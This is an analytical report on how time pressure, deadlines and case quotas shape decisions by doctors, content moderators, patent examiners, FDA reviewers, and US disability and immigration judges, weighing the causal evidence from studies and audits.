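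| Opioid with a benzodiazepine | 3.4% | −0.01 points | −3% |
| Drug to avoid in older people | 1.1% | +0.004 points | +4% |

The antibiotic result is in the predicted direction but very small. If the relationship is linear, making visits ten minutes longer would lower the rate of needless prescriptions from 55.7% to 54.6%. Ten minutes is more than half of the 18.9 minutes that a typical doctor in the study averaged per visit. Lack of time during the visit can therefore explain only a small part of this overprescribing. The doctor's habits and the patient's expectations may matter far more.

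The result for older patients was the opposite of what the time-pressure explanation predicts. Neprash and colleagues consider the increase too small to matter clinically, which is fair in absolute terms, but relative to its average rate it is as large as the decrease in the other two. If the opioid result counts as support for the time-pressure explanation, the result for older patients should count against it.

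Neprash and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for the difference, though their data cannot test it. A visit about a respiratory infection usually has one subject, so an extra minute goes to that subject. An older patient with several conditions may need it for something else. Many of the prescriptions for drugs that older patients should avoid were probably refills, and renewing one is quicker than discussing whether to stop it. Clinicians may therefore make the same low-effort decision in short and long visits, because they spend the extra time on other subjects.

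The direction of cause is also uncertain. Prescribing an antibiotic may shorten a visit by ending a conversation that would otherwise have gone on. That would suggest that prescribing takes less work, but not that a shortage of time leads doctors to prescribe. Coding could also bias the result, because in a longer visit the doctor may record a different diagnosis, one for which antibiotics are appropriate, and the visit would then drop out of the comparison. Neprash and colleagues warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

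Scheduling longer appointments might not make visits much longer. After adjustment for other differences, visits scheduled for 30 minutes lasted only 4 minutes longer than visits scheduled for 10. Each extra minute was associated with a 0.11 percentage point lower chance of a needless antibiotic, so moving a patient from the shorter slot to the longer one would lower that chance by less than half a percentage point, even if the whole association were causal. A stronger study would randomly assign slots of different lengths and record both what doctors prescribed and which treatments they should have given but didn't. It would also have to separate the length of a visit from when it falls in the day, since doctors may prescribe differently late in a session.

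### Content moderators: about 40 seconds a post

Content moderators have far less time per item than doctors or patent examiners. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate by Barrett that moderators at social media platforms process 600 to 800 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that is 36 to 48 seconds per item. These are averages, and a moderator can read a short text post in a few seconds but may need minutes for a video.

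A platform's rules affect how much work each verdict takes. A moderator typically has to decide which rule a post breaks before removing it, but may not need a reason to leave it up. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires a platform to give reasons to a user whose post it removes. If the platform leaves up a post that someone reported as illegal, it only has to tell that person what it decided and how to contest it. However, software can write these notices, so the difference may not add to the moderator's work.

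How an employer scores mistakes probably matters more. Suppose the employer compares a moderator's verdicts with an auditor's and counts every disagreement as an error. People often disagree about these posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports a kappa of 0.50 among the people who labelled posts, using a version of the statistic for more than two reviewers. Suppose the moderator and the auditor also have a kappa of 0.50 on whether to remove a post, and both remove the same share of posts. The table compares a moderator who reads every post with one who reads none.

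| Posts the auditor would remove | Agreement if the moderator reads every post | Agreement if the moderator leaves everything up | Agreement if the moderator removes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 84% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 84% | 20% | 80% |

When few posts break the rules, reading them hardly improves a moderator's score. Leaving a doubtful post up then takes less work, and false approvals lower the score only slightly. If software has already filtered the queue so that most posts break the rules, removal becomes the safer guess and false rejections have little effect on the score. An employer can change this by penalising one kind of mistake more heavily. A moderator who could lose their job for missing a threat, but not for deleting a joke, has good reason to remove anything doubtful.

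The claim that hurried reviewers drift toward the decision that takes less work is a prediction from incentives, and the experiments on moderation do not test it. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a controlled trial of a tool that protects moderators by altering hateful comments, for example by concealing the target or paraphrasing the insults. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Participants who read paraphrased comments, or who could reveal the original wording, took longer than the others but were not clearly more accurate. Because they also read different text, the trial cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of wording.

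*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) is based on an experiment that recorded how long 1,854 US adults took to choose which of two posts was more likely to break a policy like X's, with 15 pairs each. Participants set their own pace, so longer times could reflect harder pairs, as they can with radiologists. The experiment also offered no low-effort decision, because both answers took one click and neither let the participant avoid a judgement. To test for drift, an experiment would need to show single posts, assign a time limit at random, and make one verdict take more work than the other.

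Many moderators review posts that software has already flagged, and the low-effort decision may be to accept the software's suggestion. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an online experiment on a different task. It randomly assigned people to work with or without a visible timer and varied when they saw an AI's recommendation. Without a timer, people who saw the recommendation before they answered were faster than other groups with AI help. They also over-relied on it more often, although their overall accuracy was similar.

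With or without a timer, people who saw the recommendation first were quicker and more over-reliant than those who saw it afterwards, so the order of information mattered even when nobody was in a hurry. With the timer, the same became true of a third group, who worked with a mixture of the two formats, and this group was also less accurate than the others. A label such as "likely hate speech" could push a hurried moderator towards removing a post, and "probably fine" could push them towards keeping it.

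### Drift or deliberate policy

A change in the approval rate can come from reviewers individually responding to a lack of time, or from a decision by their managers. GS-14 patent examiners applied the same law in the same years as GS-12 examiners, but they had less time and granted more patents, though the patent office had not told them to. At Cigna, managers estimated how many more claims for the nerve test the company would deny, weighed the savings against what the presentation called "a negative customer experience", and went ahead. The additional denials were the expected result of that decision, even if no individual doctor wanted to refuse more claims.

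If reviewers favor the low-effort decision because they are hurried, rather than because of policy, they should choose it less often when given more time. At the patent office, the validity of secondary drug patents improved after examiners got two more hours per application, though other reforms that year may have helped. More time would have changed little for Cigna's doctors if, as former employees told ProPublica, the system was set up for them to sign batches without opening patients' files.

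The timing of a change also helps to distinguish drift from a new policy. A policy usually affects all reviewers on the same date and only the items it covers, such as claims for one listed test. Drift should rise and fall with each reviewer's own workload. It should also favour the decision that takes less work. If an insurer's staff began to contest every $100 claim even though each refusal took them hours, time pressure could not explain the change, and there would have to be another cause, such as an instruction or a bonus.

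Managers can also cause this drift on purpose, without ordering any particular verdict. An insurer that wants more refusals can let staff refuse with one click but require a written justification for each payment. A software company that wants fewer interruptions can do the reverse, with a large "approve" button and a form for every rejection. Reviewers would still make each decision themselves, and the records would show no instruction to approve or reject. An auditor would have to measure how long each verdict takes to enter and compare error rates before and after the form changed to detect this.

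## Deadlines and the rush at the end of a quota period

The US patent office gives examiners an average number of hours per application but counts their output only when a quota period closes, so an examiner can work slowly one week and rush the next. End-loading means finishing a disproportionate share of items just before the period closes. Examiners granted more patents when promotions cut their hours per application, but they rejected more applications in the rush before a deadline.

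### Two weeks, a quarter and a year

An examiner earns one credit for the first decision on an application and another when the case closes, whatever the verdict. Supervisors compare these credits with the quota every two weeks, usually on a Monday, and again every quarter, when examiners can make up for two-week targets they missed. Examiners who fall short can lose their jobs, and those who exceed the quota can earn bonuses and promotions. Because the backlog means they never run out of applications, their busy and quiet days are easier to interpret than those of salespeople, who may sell little early in a month because nobody is buying.

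In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) traced when examiners finished their work on nearly 2 million applications. Output was lowest at the start of each two-week period, rose gradually and spiked on the last day, with higher spikes at the end of a quarter. Examiners completed 48% of first decisions on the last day of a period, compared with 35% of second decisions and 11% of third ones. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners put off the first decision most because it includes getting to know the invention.

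The 10% baseline for the share of decisions made on the last day comes from dividing a period evenly into ten working days, but it is too low for tasks this large. A steady examiner who spends two and a half days on each decision makes four in two weeks and finishes one of them, or 25%, on the last day. Some bunching would therefore appear even if nobody put off work. What examiners decided on the last day is better evidence of a rush than how many decisions they made.

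### Why the rush produced rejections

Frakes and Wasserman found that the same examiner was about 10 percentage points less likely to grant a patent at the first decision on the last day of a quota period than on other days. Their figures imply that examiners granted about 16% of applications at the first decision on other days and 6% on the last day, a fall of nearly two-thirds. Frakes and Wasserman report an 87% fall because they divide the gap by the average for all days. The gap was about 4 points for an examiner who left 20% of first decisions until the last day and 17 points for one who left 80%.

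A patent examiner can write a grant more quickly than a rejection, but a grant ends the examination, and a bad one can count against the examiner. After a first rejection, the applicant replies and the examiner gets a second chance to search properly, often months later. Patent lawyers call a hasty rejection a "shotgun" rejection. For example, an examiner might cite a scientific article that does not describe the invention, and the applicant would only have to point this out. A hasty rejection earns the same credit as a careful one, so it is the low-effort decision on the day of the deadline, even if it makes the whole case longer.

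Later events in these cases fit this explanation. After a last-day rejection, examiners were 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to issue a second provisional rejection (the average was 16.5%), which usually means that the first one missed something. Still, examiners seem to have corrected most of their hasty rejections. The applications were only 1.8 points less likely to end in a patent (the average was 71%), and some of that difference may come from applicants who gave up during the longer process. Patents that began with a last-day decision were also only 0.6 points less likely to have been allowed by both the European and Japanese offices.

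The main cost was delay. Applications with a last-day first decision took 50 days longer, compared with an average of 1,129 days from filing to outcome. Frakes and Wasserman estimate what this did to the backlog:

- About half of the 500,000 applications a year had a last-day first decision, which adds more than 12 million days.
- At about 1,128 days per application, that equals roughly 11,000 applications.
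- The backlog was growing by about 66,000 applications a year, so end-loading may have caused up to 17% of the growth.

An application takes up no examiner's time while it waits, but this calculation counts every day it is pending as lost examining capacity. The extra work is a better measure. Last-day decisions led to about 0.03 more requests for continued examination per application, or some 8,000 a year. Reopening a familiar application probably takes less time than starting a new one, so the true share of backlog growth is likely well below 17%.

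### Procrastination or saving the close calls

Frakes and Wasserman think that examiners procrastinated, meaning that they put off work they had intended to do earlier. Several other explanations could account for the spike but explain little else. The decisions submitted at the deadline included more hasty rejections than usual, which we wouldn't expect if examiners had finished their decisions steadily and submitted them together. Supervisors delaying their approvals until the deadline can't fully explain the spike either, because examiners who could sign their own first decisions still completed 44% of them on the last day.

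Examiners may also have handled clear cases first and saved close calls for last, which is harder to rule out. A doubtful application is less likely to earn an immediate grant and more likely to need several rounds, so this would produce both the rejections and the delay even if examiners did not procrastinate. Frakes and Wasserman reply that examiners would have had to hold back about half their cases, far more than they could reconsider.

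They also compared applications by how much the examiner end-loaded that year, instead of by the day of the decision. Since assignment is more or less random, an examiner should not receive more close calls in a year of heavy end-loading. The estimates were similar, which is good evidence that sorting isn't the whole explanation. But something else that changed from year to year, such as an examiner's workload, could have affected both end-loading and rejections.

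Telework provided another test. From 2006, the office let experienced examiners work from home at least four days a week, and they joined the programme at different times. Frakes and Wasserman compared how each examiner's work changed after joining with how it changed among colleagues whose arrangements stayed the same. The share of first decisions completed on the last day immediately rose by 7 percentage points, or nearly 14%. Before then, the share had followed the same trend in both groups, and joining did not change an examiner's quota.

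Examiners working from home have less supervision, which should make procrastination easier. They have no obvious reason to save more close calls for the end of the quota period, although they may do so because they can't ask the colleague next door about a doubtful case. End-loading returned to its earlier level after several years, but the gap in first-round grants stayed wide. That gap had arguably begun to widen before telework started, which weakens this part of the evidence. The sudden rise in end-loading supports procrastination as one cause, but a 7-point change isn't enough to determine how much of the original 48% procrastination explains.

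### The 2011 reform

In 2011, the patent office kept the two-week quota and added a score for the average number of days examiners took to act on their cases. The score made up 20% of an examiner's performance rating. Examiners with good scores could earn a bonus of 0.25 to 0.75% of salary, plus another 0.5 to 1% for meeting the targets over four quarters. An examiner who could finish a decision on 1 April now had a reason not to hold it until a deadline on 12 April.

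Frakes and Wasserman compared the three years before the reform with the three years after. The table covers GS-14 examiners, who can sign their own decisions and so control when they finish. It uses disagreement with the European office as a rough measure of error.

| First decisions by GS-14 examiners | Last day, 2008–10 | Other days, 2008–10 | Last day, 2012–14 | Other days, 2012–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
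| Share of all first decisions | 42% | 58% | 21% | 79% |
| Granted at the first decision | 5% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Granted in the end | 74% | 78% | 81% | 81% |
| Average days from first decision to outcome | 333 | 252 | 262 | 240 |
| Outcome differs from the European office's | 33% | 32% | 29% | 29% |

End-loading fell by half within months of the new score, and the last-day gap in first-round grants disappeared. Before the reform, the share of grants had also fallen steadily over the first 13 days of the period. Afterwards, it varied by only 0.2 points from one day to another.

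The steady fall before the reform suggests that examiners did some sorting, granting easy applications early and leaving harder cases for later. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that sorting played a very small part, because adjusting for the number and length of an application's claims hardly changed the pattern. However, these features are weak indicators of how doubtful a case is.

The averages suggest that case order played a larger role. If haste alone had caused the last-day gap, removing it should have raised the overall share of first-round grants from 16% to about 23%, the rate on other days. The share rose only to 18%. Unless examiners became stricter for other reasons, or now hurry a little every day, much of the gap came from the order in which they took their cases.

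#### Senior and junior examiners

Other things changed at the patent office around 2011. In 2010, for example, every examiner received two extra hours per application. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared GS-14 examiners with those at GS-11 and below. Junior examiners earn credit only when a supervisor signs their decision, so they have less control over its date and less to gain from finishing early. The comparison leaves out GS-12 and GS-13 examiners because the reform also changed when they received credit.

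Starting in 2011, cases sped up more for senior examiners than for junior ones, as expected if the reform saved time. The two groups' trends had not been diverging in the years before. Senior examiners' first-round grants also rose relative to junior examiners'. Sorting alone would not cause this, since changing the order of cases does not change the total number of grants. Among senior examiners, cases sped up most in departments that had end-loaded most. Together, these results make it likely that the reform prevented some hasty rejections.

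The difference in error rates between senior and junior examiners did not measurably change. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because only about a third of applications have a European counterpart. The reform also affected junior examiners, so the comparison shows the direction of its effects better than their size. The number of senior examiners did not fall relative to the number of junior examiners, so there was no sign that daily pressure made senior examiners leave.

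### A model of putting work off

Economists explain procrastination with present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive today. In the usual model, a cost or benefit *k* days away counts βδᵏ times as much as it would today. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and is close to 1 for short delays, while a β below 1 means present bias.

Suppose an examiner has a β of 0.7, meaning that future effort gets 70% of the weight of effort today. An hour of work takes 1 unit of effort today but 1.2 in the rush on the last day. Today, the later hour counts as only 0.84 units (0.7 × 1.2), so the examiner waits, and does so again the next morning for the same reason. On the last day the hour takes the full 1.2 units, and the examiner may cut the work short.

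Nakajima, Sasaki and Tamura (2020), in *Examining Patent Examiners*, estimated present bias (β) for 710 examiners in biotechnology and organic chemistry, using decisions from 2001 to 2009. They counted a first decision as a failure if the examiner's next decision was another provisional rejection. Failures were about 1.5 times as common at the end of a two-week period as at the beginning.

Researchers used public holidays to separate present bias from lack of skill. A holiday cuts the period from ten working days to nine, but examiners made as many first decisions as in other periods. A steady worker loses a tenth of the time and should make more mistakes. A holiday should matter less to a procrastinator, who would have wasted the early days anyway, and more to an examiner who lacks skill. Examiners who failed more often were less affected by holidays, as the theory of present bias predicts.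 However, examiners who rush every case regardless of how much time they have would produce the same pattern.

Nakajima and colleagues estimate that more than half of the examiners were present-biased. In their simulation, replacing the two-week quota with a one-week quota of half the size cut failures by about 30%. This figure depends on the model being right about why examiners fail, and nobody has tested it by changing the quota.

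The spikes were smaller after the reform but still prominent, according to NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity* (2024), a summary of the reform study. In *Heartbeat of the USPTO*, Crouch charts more than a million decisions from 2022 to 2024 and shows that output still peaks every two weeks, with a higher peak each quarter and a less regular one at the end of the fiscal year. USPTO (2026) also says in a press release that the second half of its fiscal year has historically been more productive. These peaks are weak evidence of hasty decisions, because in the years after the reform examiners still finished a fifth of first decisions on the last day without rejecting more of them.

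### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A deadline can do more harm when the hurried decision is an approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, examined whether drugs the agency approved just before its deadlines later proved less safe.

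Carpenter's first study found severe safety problems, defined as a market withdrawal or a "black box" warning (the FDA's most serious), in 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of other drugs. The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records were also missing many. His corrected figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005 were 15% of the 88 approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

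Most of the gap remained after the correction. But these percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings can change the result noticeably. Even if every record is now right, the true difference could plausibly be from 2 to 18 percentage points.

A larger analysis by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) also found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that approvals from those weeks had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables and has several clear errors in its data. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written to the journal about the first study. The FDA has an interest in defending its reviews, but the objection about confounding is still reasonable.

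Reviewers can approve a drug early if it has clear benefits and few side effects. A drug that raises doubts takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches, and it is also more likely to cause harm later. The same problem arises with patent examiners who save close calls for last. Safety records also omit any good drugs that the FDA refused in haste.

Comparing drugs that the FDA approves just before a deadline with those it approves just after would help separate the effects of haste from those of difficult applications. Reviewers probably have at least as many doubts about a drug approved a month late as about one approved a week early. If the late approvals turned out to be safer, difficulty alone could not explain the problems with drugs approved just before the deadline.

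## Case quotas for disability and immigration judges

US disability judges have argued in court that a yearly quota led some of them to grant benefits to people who did not qualify. After US immigration judges received a quota in 2018, they ordered more people to leave the country. Both groups work for government agencies, which can set their workloads and discipline them.

### What the judges decide

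A disability judge decides whether an illness or injury will keep someone from doing any substantial work for at least a year. The Social Security Administration (SSA) has already refused most of these claims, usually twice. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) reports that some files contain thousands of medical records. The judge reads the file and usually holds a hearing, then gives a staff writer the decision and the reasons for it, and edits and signs the writer's draft.

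A claimant who loses can appeal to SSA's Appeals Council and then to a federal court. The government cannot appeal an award, as the Cato Institute points out, and has no lawyer at the hearing. Appeals therefore rarely reveal false approvals, as at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, though SSA re-examines a sample of awards before it pays them.

An immigration judge decides whether the government may remove a noncitizen from the country and whether to grant protection such as asylum. A government lawyer argues the government's side, and either side can appeal. The judge holds short hearings before the main one to check documents and set dates. *An Immigration Judge Chasing a Quota*, Guo's profile of the Los Angeles judge Ashley Tabaddor, reports that these short hearings take three to four minutes on average. If the noncitizen misses a hearing, the judge can order their removal without hearing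 their case, and the noncitizen cannot directly appeal.

The table assumes that a judge works 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave. Its figures come from the inspector general's 2025 report, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's earlier report *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012), and the memo *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (2025) by Owen, the acting head of the immigration courts.

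| Cases a year | Where the number comes from | Hours per case |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | average disability judge, fiscal year 2023 | 6.0 |
| 500 | lower end of the disability goal | 3.6 |
| 700 | upper end of the disability goal, and the 2018 immigration quota | 2.6 |
| 958 | average immigration judge, fiscal year 2024 | 1.9 |
| 1,200 | most new cases a disability judge could receive in fiscal year 2012 | 1.5 |
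| 3,620 | busiest disability judge, fiscal year 2010 | 0.5 |

The two averages include judges with other duties, so a full-time judge had less time per case than the averages suggest. Some of the cases counted in all the figures also end without a full hearing, which leaves judges more time for the rest.

### The disability judges' lawsuit

In October 2007, SSA's chief judge asked every disability judge to issue 500 to 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year to reduce the backlog. At the time, 56% were deciding fewer than 500, according to *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (Posner, 2015), the opinion that decided the judges' lawsuit. By fiscal year 2010, 59% were finishing at least 500 cases, including dismissals. SSA called the target a goal, but the House Oversight Committee reported that managers held "bad office" conference calls with offices that missed their targets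 and threatened to restrict telework for judges who fell behind.

The judges' union sued in 2013. According to BenefitsPRO's *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (2013), it called the goal an illegal quota and said that judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have refused, because an award clears a case faster. Courthouse News noted that the union's president, Randall Frye, said he had never done this and could not name a judge who had. In the inspector general's interviews for the 2012 report, seven of about 95 judges suggested that colleagues under pressure may have granted more claims. This testimony is weak evidence in either direction, because judges have little reason to admit to wrong awards and a union that wants a lighter workload has reason to allege them.

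The appeals court ruled against the judges in January 2015. Posner assumed for argument's sake that the goal was a quota and that it increased awards. He held that the increase would be an unintended side effect, which the law protecting judges' independence does not forbid. SSA was under pressure to spend less on benefits, and nobody claimed that it wanted more awards. Posner compared the judges to a worker who bones chickens on a conveyor belt. If the belt speeds up, the worker leaves more bones in the meat, but nobody would say the worker had lost their independence. He added that an extreme rule, such as a 15-minute limit on hearings, might violate claimants' right to a fair process.

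A second judge, Ripple, agreed with the result but objected to making it depend on the agency's motives, which courts would struggle to establish. Neither opinion settled whether the quota increased awards, because the lower court had dismissed the case before hearing evidence.

### Why judges who decide more may also grant more

Granting a claim usually takes a disability judge less work than refusing it. SSA has estimated that a full award takes about four hours to draft and a refusal or partial award about eight. Staff writers do most of the drafting, however, so the judge probably saves less than four hours by granting in full. A court may also send a refusal back for more work. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, courts were sending 45% of the disability cases they reviewed back to SSA.

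Suppose an award takes three hours of a judge's own time and a refusal takes five. A judge who works 1,800 hours a year and grants 60% of claims spends an average of 3.8 hours on each and decides 474 a year. To reach 500 without working longer or spending less time on each kind of decision, the judge would have to grant 70%.

Given the same numbers, judges who grant more claims would also decide more cases, even without a quota. If two judges worked the same hours and ignored the goal, one who granted 80% of claims would decide 529 a year, and one who granted 40% would decide 429. The link between volume and awards may therefore exist because awards take less time, rather than because judges grant more claims in order to finish more cases.

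The 2012 report compared judges with colleagues in the same offices, looking at the 12 judges with the highest award rates and the 12 with the lowest. Nine of the 12 most generous judges decided more cases than their colleagues' average, and eight of the 12 strictest decided fewer. If volume and award rate were unrelated, at least 17 of the 24 would fit this pattern only about 3% of the time. One exception was a strict judge in Shreveport, Louisiana, who decided 1,274 cases while colleagues averaged 504.

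Some of the generous judges also had different cases from their colleagues. Three of the 12 made 72 to 97% of their decisions without a hearing, which judges mostly do when the file already supports an award. SSA's policy is to assign cases in rotation, but some offices sent these cases to particular judges because others preferred to hold a hearing every time. Getting these cases would raise a judge's output and award rate, even if every decision were right.

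By fiscal year 2023, SSA had no minimum target, and only three of the 12 most generous judges decided more cases than their colleagues. We would expect this if the quota had caused the earlier link. But disability judges were averaging 301 cases a year, and SSA expects 500 to 700 only when enough cases are waiting. If cases were scarce, judges who worked quickly may have run out of them.

#### Awards fell while output rose

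Between fiscal years 2007 and 2011, the number of claims disability judges decided each year rose by a third, from about 472,000 to 629,000. Awards increased by 16% and refusals by 79%, so the award rate fell from 72% to 62%. From 2008, senior staff attorneys took over some of the clearest awards, which explains part of the fall. With their decisions included, the rate still fell to 65%.

If the quota pushed judges to grant more claims, other changes outweighed it. For example, the claims may have become weaker as their number grew. The award rate fell further, to 53.5% in fiscal year 2015, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judge Allowance Rates, Quality, and Length of Service* (2017). That later fall is weaker evidence against such an effect, because the goal influenced judges less by then. Only 26% were meeting it in 2016, according to FedWeek's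 *Audit Finds Wide Range of Performance By ALJs* (2017).

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) found that claimants with a lawyer or other representative won benefits at nearly three times the rate of those without one, but it found no apparent link between award rates and the share of backlogged claims in an office. The lack of a link is evidence against a large effect of queue pressure on award rates. It is weaker evidence about the quota, because the quota applied to judges in offices with both long and short backlogs.

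A better test would follow individual judges through the year. A judge who has decided 440 cases with a month left has more reason to grant doubtful claims than one who has already decided more than 500. If the quota led judges to grant more claims, the first judge's award rate should rise in the last month and fall when the new year begins.

### Reviews of the highest-volume judges

Members of Congress asked the inspector general to examine judges who decided many cases and granted most of them. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) identified 44 who had finished at least 700 cases and granted at least 85% of claims in two or more years from 2007 to 2013. The auditors drew a random sample of 275 from the roughly 180,000 awards these judges had made, and questioned 216 of them. SSA's own quality reviewers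 examined those 216 and found 88 sound. They would have sent 108 back for a new decision and reversed five.

The inspector general estimated that 38 of the 275 awards (14%) would have ended in refusal or dismissal:

- the five that the quality reviewers would have reversed
- 29 of the 108 they would have sent back, based on what these judges had done with earlier cases that came back to them
- four of the 28 cases with missing records, based on the error rate in the others.

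At that rate, about 24,900 of the 180,000 awards would be false approvals, with $2 billion in payments. The estimate may be too low, because it relies on judges to overturn their own awards.

In a separate check of awards from fiscal year 2011, quality reviewers sent back 32% of these judges' decisions, compared with 17% for all judges. About 9% of the group's sampled awards ended in refusal or dismissal, compared with 4% for all judges. This is good evidence that the group made more false approvals than usual, but not that speed was the reason. The inspector general selected the judges for high approval rates as well as high volume, and a judge who grants nearly every claim will approve more faulty ones at any speed. A fairer comparison would be with judges who granted claims just as often but decided 500 cases a year.

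The goal cannot have forced these judges to work as fast as they did, because 500 cases would have met it. The number who met the inspector general's criteria fell from 32 in fiscal year 2009 to seven in 2013. SSA lowered its cap on new cases per judge from 1,200 in 2012 to 960 in 2013 and began to review individual judges' decisions, and some of the 44 judges left. Any of these changes could have reduced the number.

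The House Oversight Committee's *Misplaced Priorities* (2014) reports that committee staff read 48 reviews of individual judges, all of which showed numerous deficiencies, including few or inadequate hearings. SSA did not choose those judges at random, so the finding cannot be generalized to other judges.

#### Huntington, West Virginia

David Daugherty, a disability judge in Huntington, West Virginia, was the best known of the very fast and generous judges. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to accepting illegal payments from Eric Conn, a lawyer who represented claimants. According to the US Justice Department, Daugherty assigned Conn's cases to himself, told Conn what medical evidence to supply, and granted every claim. He received more than $609,000 for about 3,100 cases, or just under $200 each.

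Weaknesses in the Social Security Administration's (SSA's) controls made it easier for a corrupt judge to award benefits without a hearing. Until 2011, SSA's software let judges reassign cases to themselves. Managers tracked how many cases each judge finished but not how many they granted, because they thought tracking grants would interfere with judges' independence. A judge who signed awards without hearings therefore looked highly productive. SSA began reviewing individual judges in fiscal year 2011, starting with a review at the Huntington office.

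Daugherty had a much stronger motive to grant claims than a quota, so his awards are not evidence that quotas cause judges to grant. Including him in a comparison of judges would strengthen the link between volume and awards for a reason unrelated to time pressure.

### The 2018 quota for immigration judges

In October 2018, the Trump administration began requiring each immigration judge to complete at least 700 cases a year, with no more than 15% of their decisions overturned or sent back on appeal. A judge who missed either target could receive a poor rating, which could endanger their job. The government said the targets would reduce the backlog, while critics said they were meant to increase deportations.

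In *How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging*, Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues compared decisions by 335 judges who heard cases both before and after the quota, so the results exclude any effect of new judges replacing old ones. They matched each later decision to earlier ones by the same judge in the same place, in cases with the same recorded characteristics, such as the person's nationality and whether they had a lawyer, were in custody or had applied for asylum.

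| Removal orders | Year before the quota | Year after | Simple rise | Rise in matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For missing a hearing, as a share of hearings | 13.4% | 18.3% | 4.9 points | about 1 point |
| After a decision on the merits, as a share of those cases | 30.7% | 38.8% | 8.1 points | 2.2 points |

Most of the unadjusted increase disappeared after matching, so it probably came largely from changes in the cases. The remaining increase would amount to about 12,000 extra removal orders in the first year, 5,000 of them for missed hearings.

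Matching cannot remove the effect of changes in the law. In June 2018, for example, Attorney General Jeff Sessions made it harder for victims of domestic or gang violence to get asylum. But Blasingame and colleagues found a significant increase even when they compared only the two months before the quota with the two months after. They also repeated the analysis with false start dates, and the true date produced the largest effect. A legal change in June could not easily explain a jump in October, so the quota policy is the most likely cause of at least part of the increase.

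#### Haste or political pressure?

Removal orders on the merits rose by 3.6 points among Democratic judges but did not measurably change among Republican judges. They rose by 4.1 points among judges who had never worked for an immigration agency, and by much less among those who had. If judges had ordered more removals only because they were short of time, their politics should have mattered less. Blasingame and colleagues conclude that judges who had been more sympathetic to immigrants changed their decisions to protect their jobs.

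The limit on reversals could have had the same effect. The administration had selected most of the judges on the appeals board, so a removal order was probably less likely to be reversed than a grant of asylum. A removal order for a missed hearing was even less likely to be reversed, because the immigrant could not appeal it directly. It also completed the case in minutes, while a judge who postponed the hearing got no credit for a completed case.

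Time pressure may still have played a part. Judges more sympathetic to immigrants may have allowed more postponements and completed fewer cases, in which case they would have had to change more to meet the quota. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing judges who completed fewer than 700 cases a year before the quota with those who completed more. If time pressure was the cause, removals should have risen mainly in the first group, whatever the judges' politics. Judges may also have scheduled quick cases first. If those cases ended in removal more often than other cases, the removal rate would have risen even if no verdict changed.

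The study measured removal orders, not asylum grants, postponements or cases sent back on appeal. It also had no independent check on whether the decisions were right, so it cannot show how many of the extra orders were false rejections.

### Court targets in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration revoked the individual targets in October 2021. In September 2025, the second Trump administration set targets for whole courts instead. Owen told courts to complete 95% of new cases within a year, or within 60 days if the person is in custody, and to finish 95% of main hearings on the day first scheduled. Her memo did not bring back the individual quota "at the present time". She argued that judges did not need it because they had averaged about 958 completions each in fiscal year 2024 without it.

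That average shows that judges can complete 700 cases, but not that they can decide that many carefully. A completion can be a contested asylum case that took a day or an order for a missed hearing that took minutes. The one-year target covers only cases filed, reopened or sent back after the memo. Courts could therefore meet it by hearing new cases before old ones, although the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) calls it mathematically impossible because cases had been pending for an average of 636 days in December 2025. Hearing new cases first would leave people already in the queue waiting longer.

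Judges can lose their jobs even without an individual quota. The number of U.S. immigration judges fell by a quarter in a year, Mathur and Bustillo (2026) report in *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges*. Judges who lost their posts said officials had not told them why, and their own explanations differed. Some believed it was because they granted asylum too often, according to Law360's *Judges See An Immigration Court Gutted From Inside*. New appointments brought the total back to nearly 700 by May 2026, according to a government announcement cited in the Center for Immigration Studies' *Trump II Boosts Immigration Judge Hiring to Alleviate the ‘Chokepoint’*. A simple comparison of decisions before and after the 2025 memo could not isolate the effect of its targets, because the judges and the threats to their jobs changed at around the same time.

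### Comparison with the patent evidence

The patent research is stronger evidence that less time changes decisions. Examiners lost time when they were promoted, which happened on different dates, and Frakes and Wasserman could check the extra grants against decisions in Europe and Japan. Immigration judges all received their quota on the same day, along with a limit on reversals, and they had a clear idea of what the government wanted. Most of the disability evidence comes from comparing different judges in a single year, and auditors who reviewed the 44 fastest and most generous judges looked only for false approvals.

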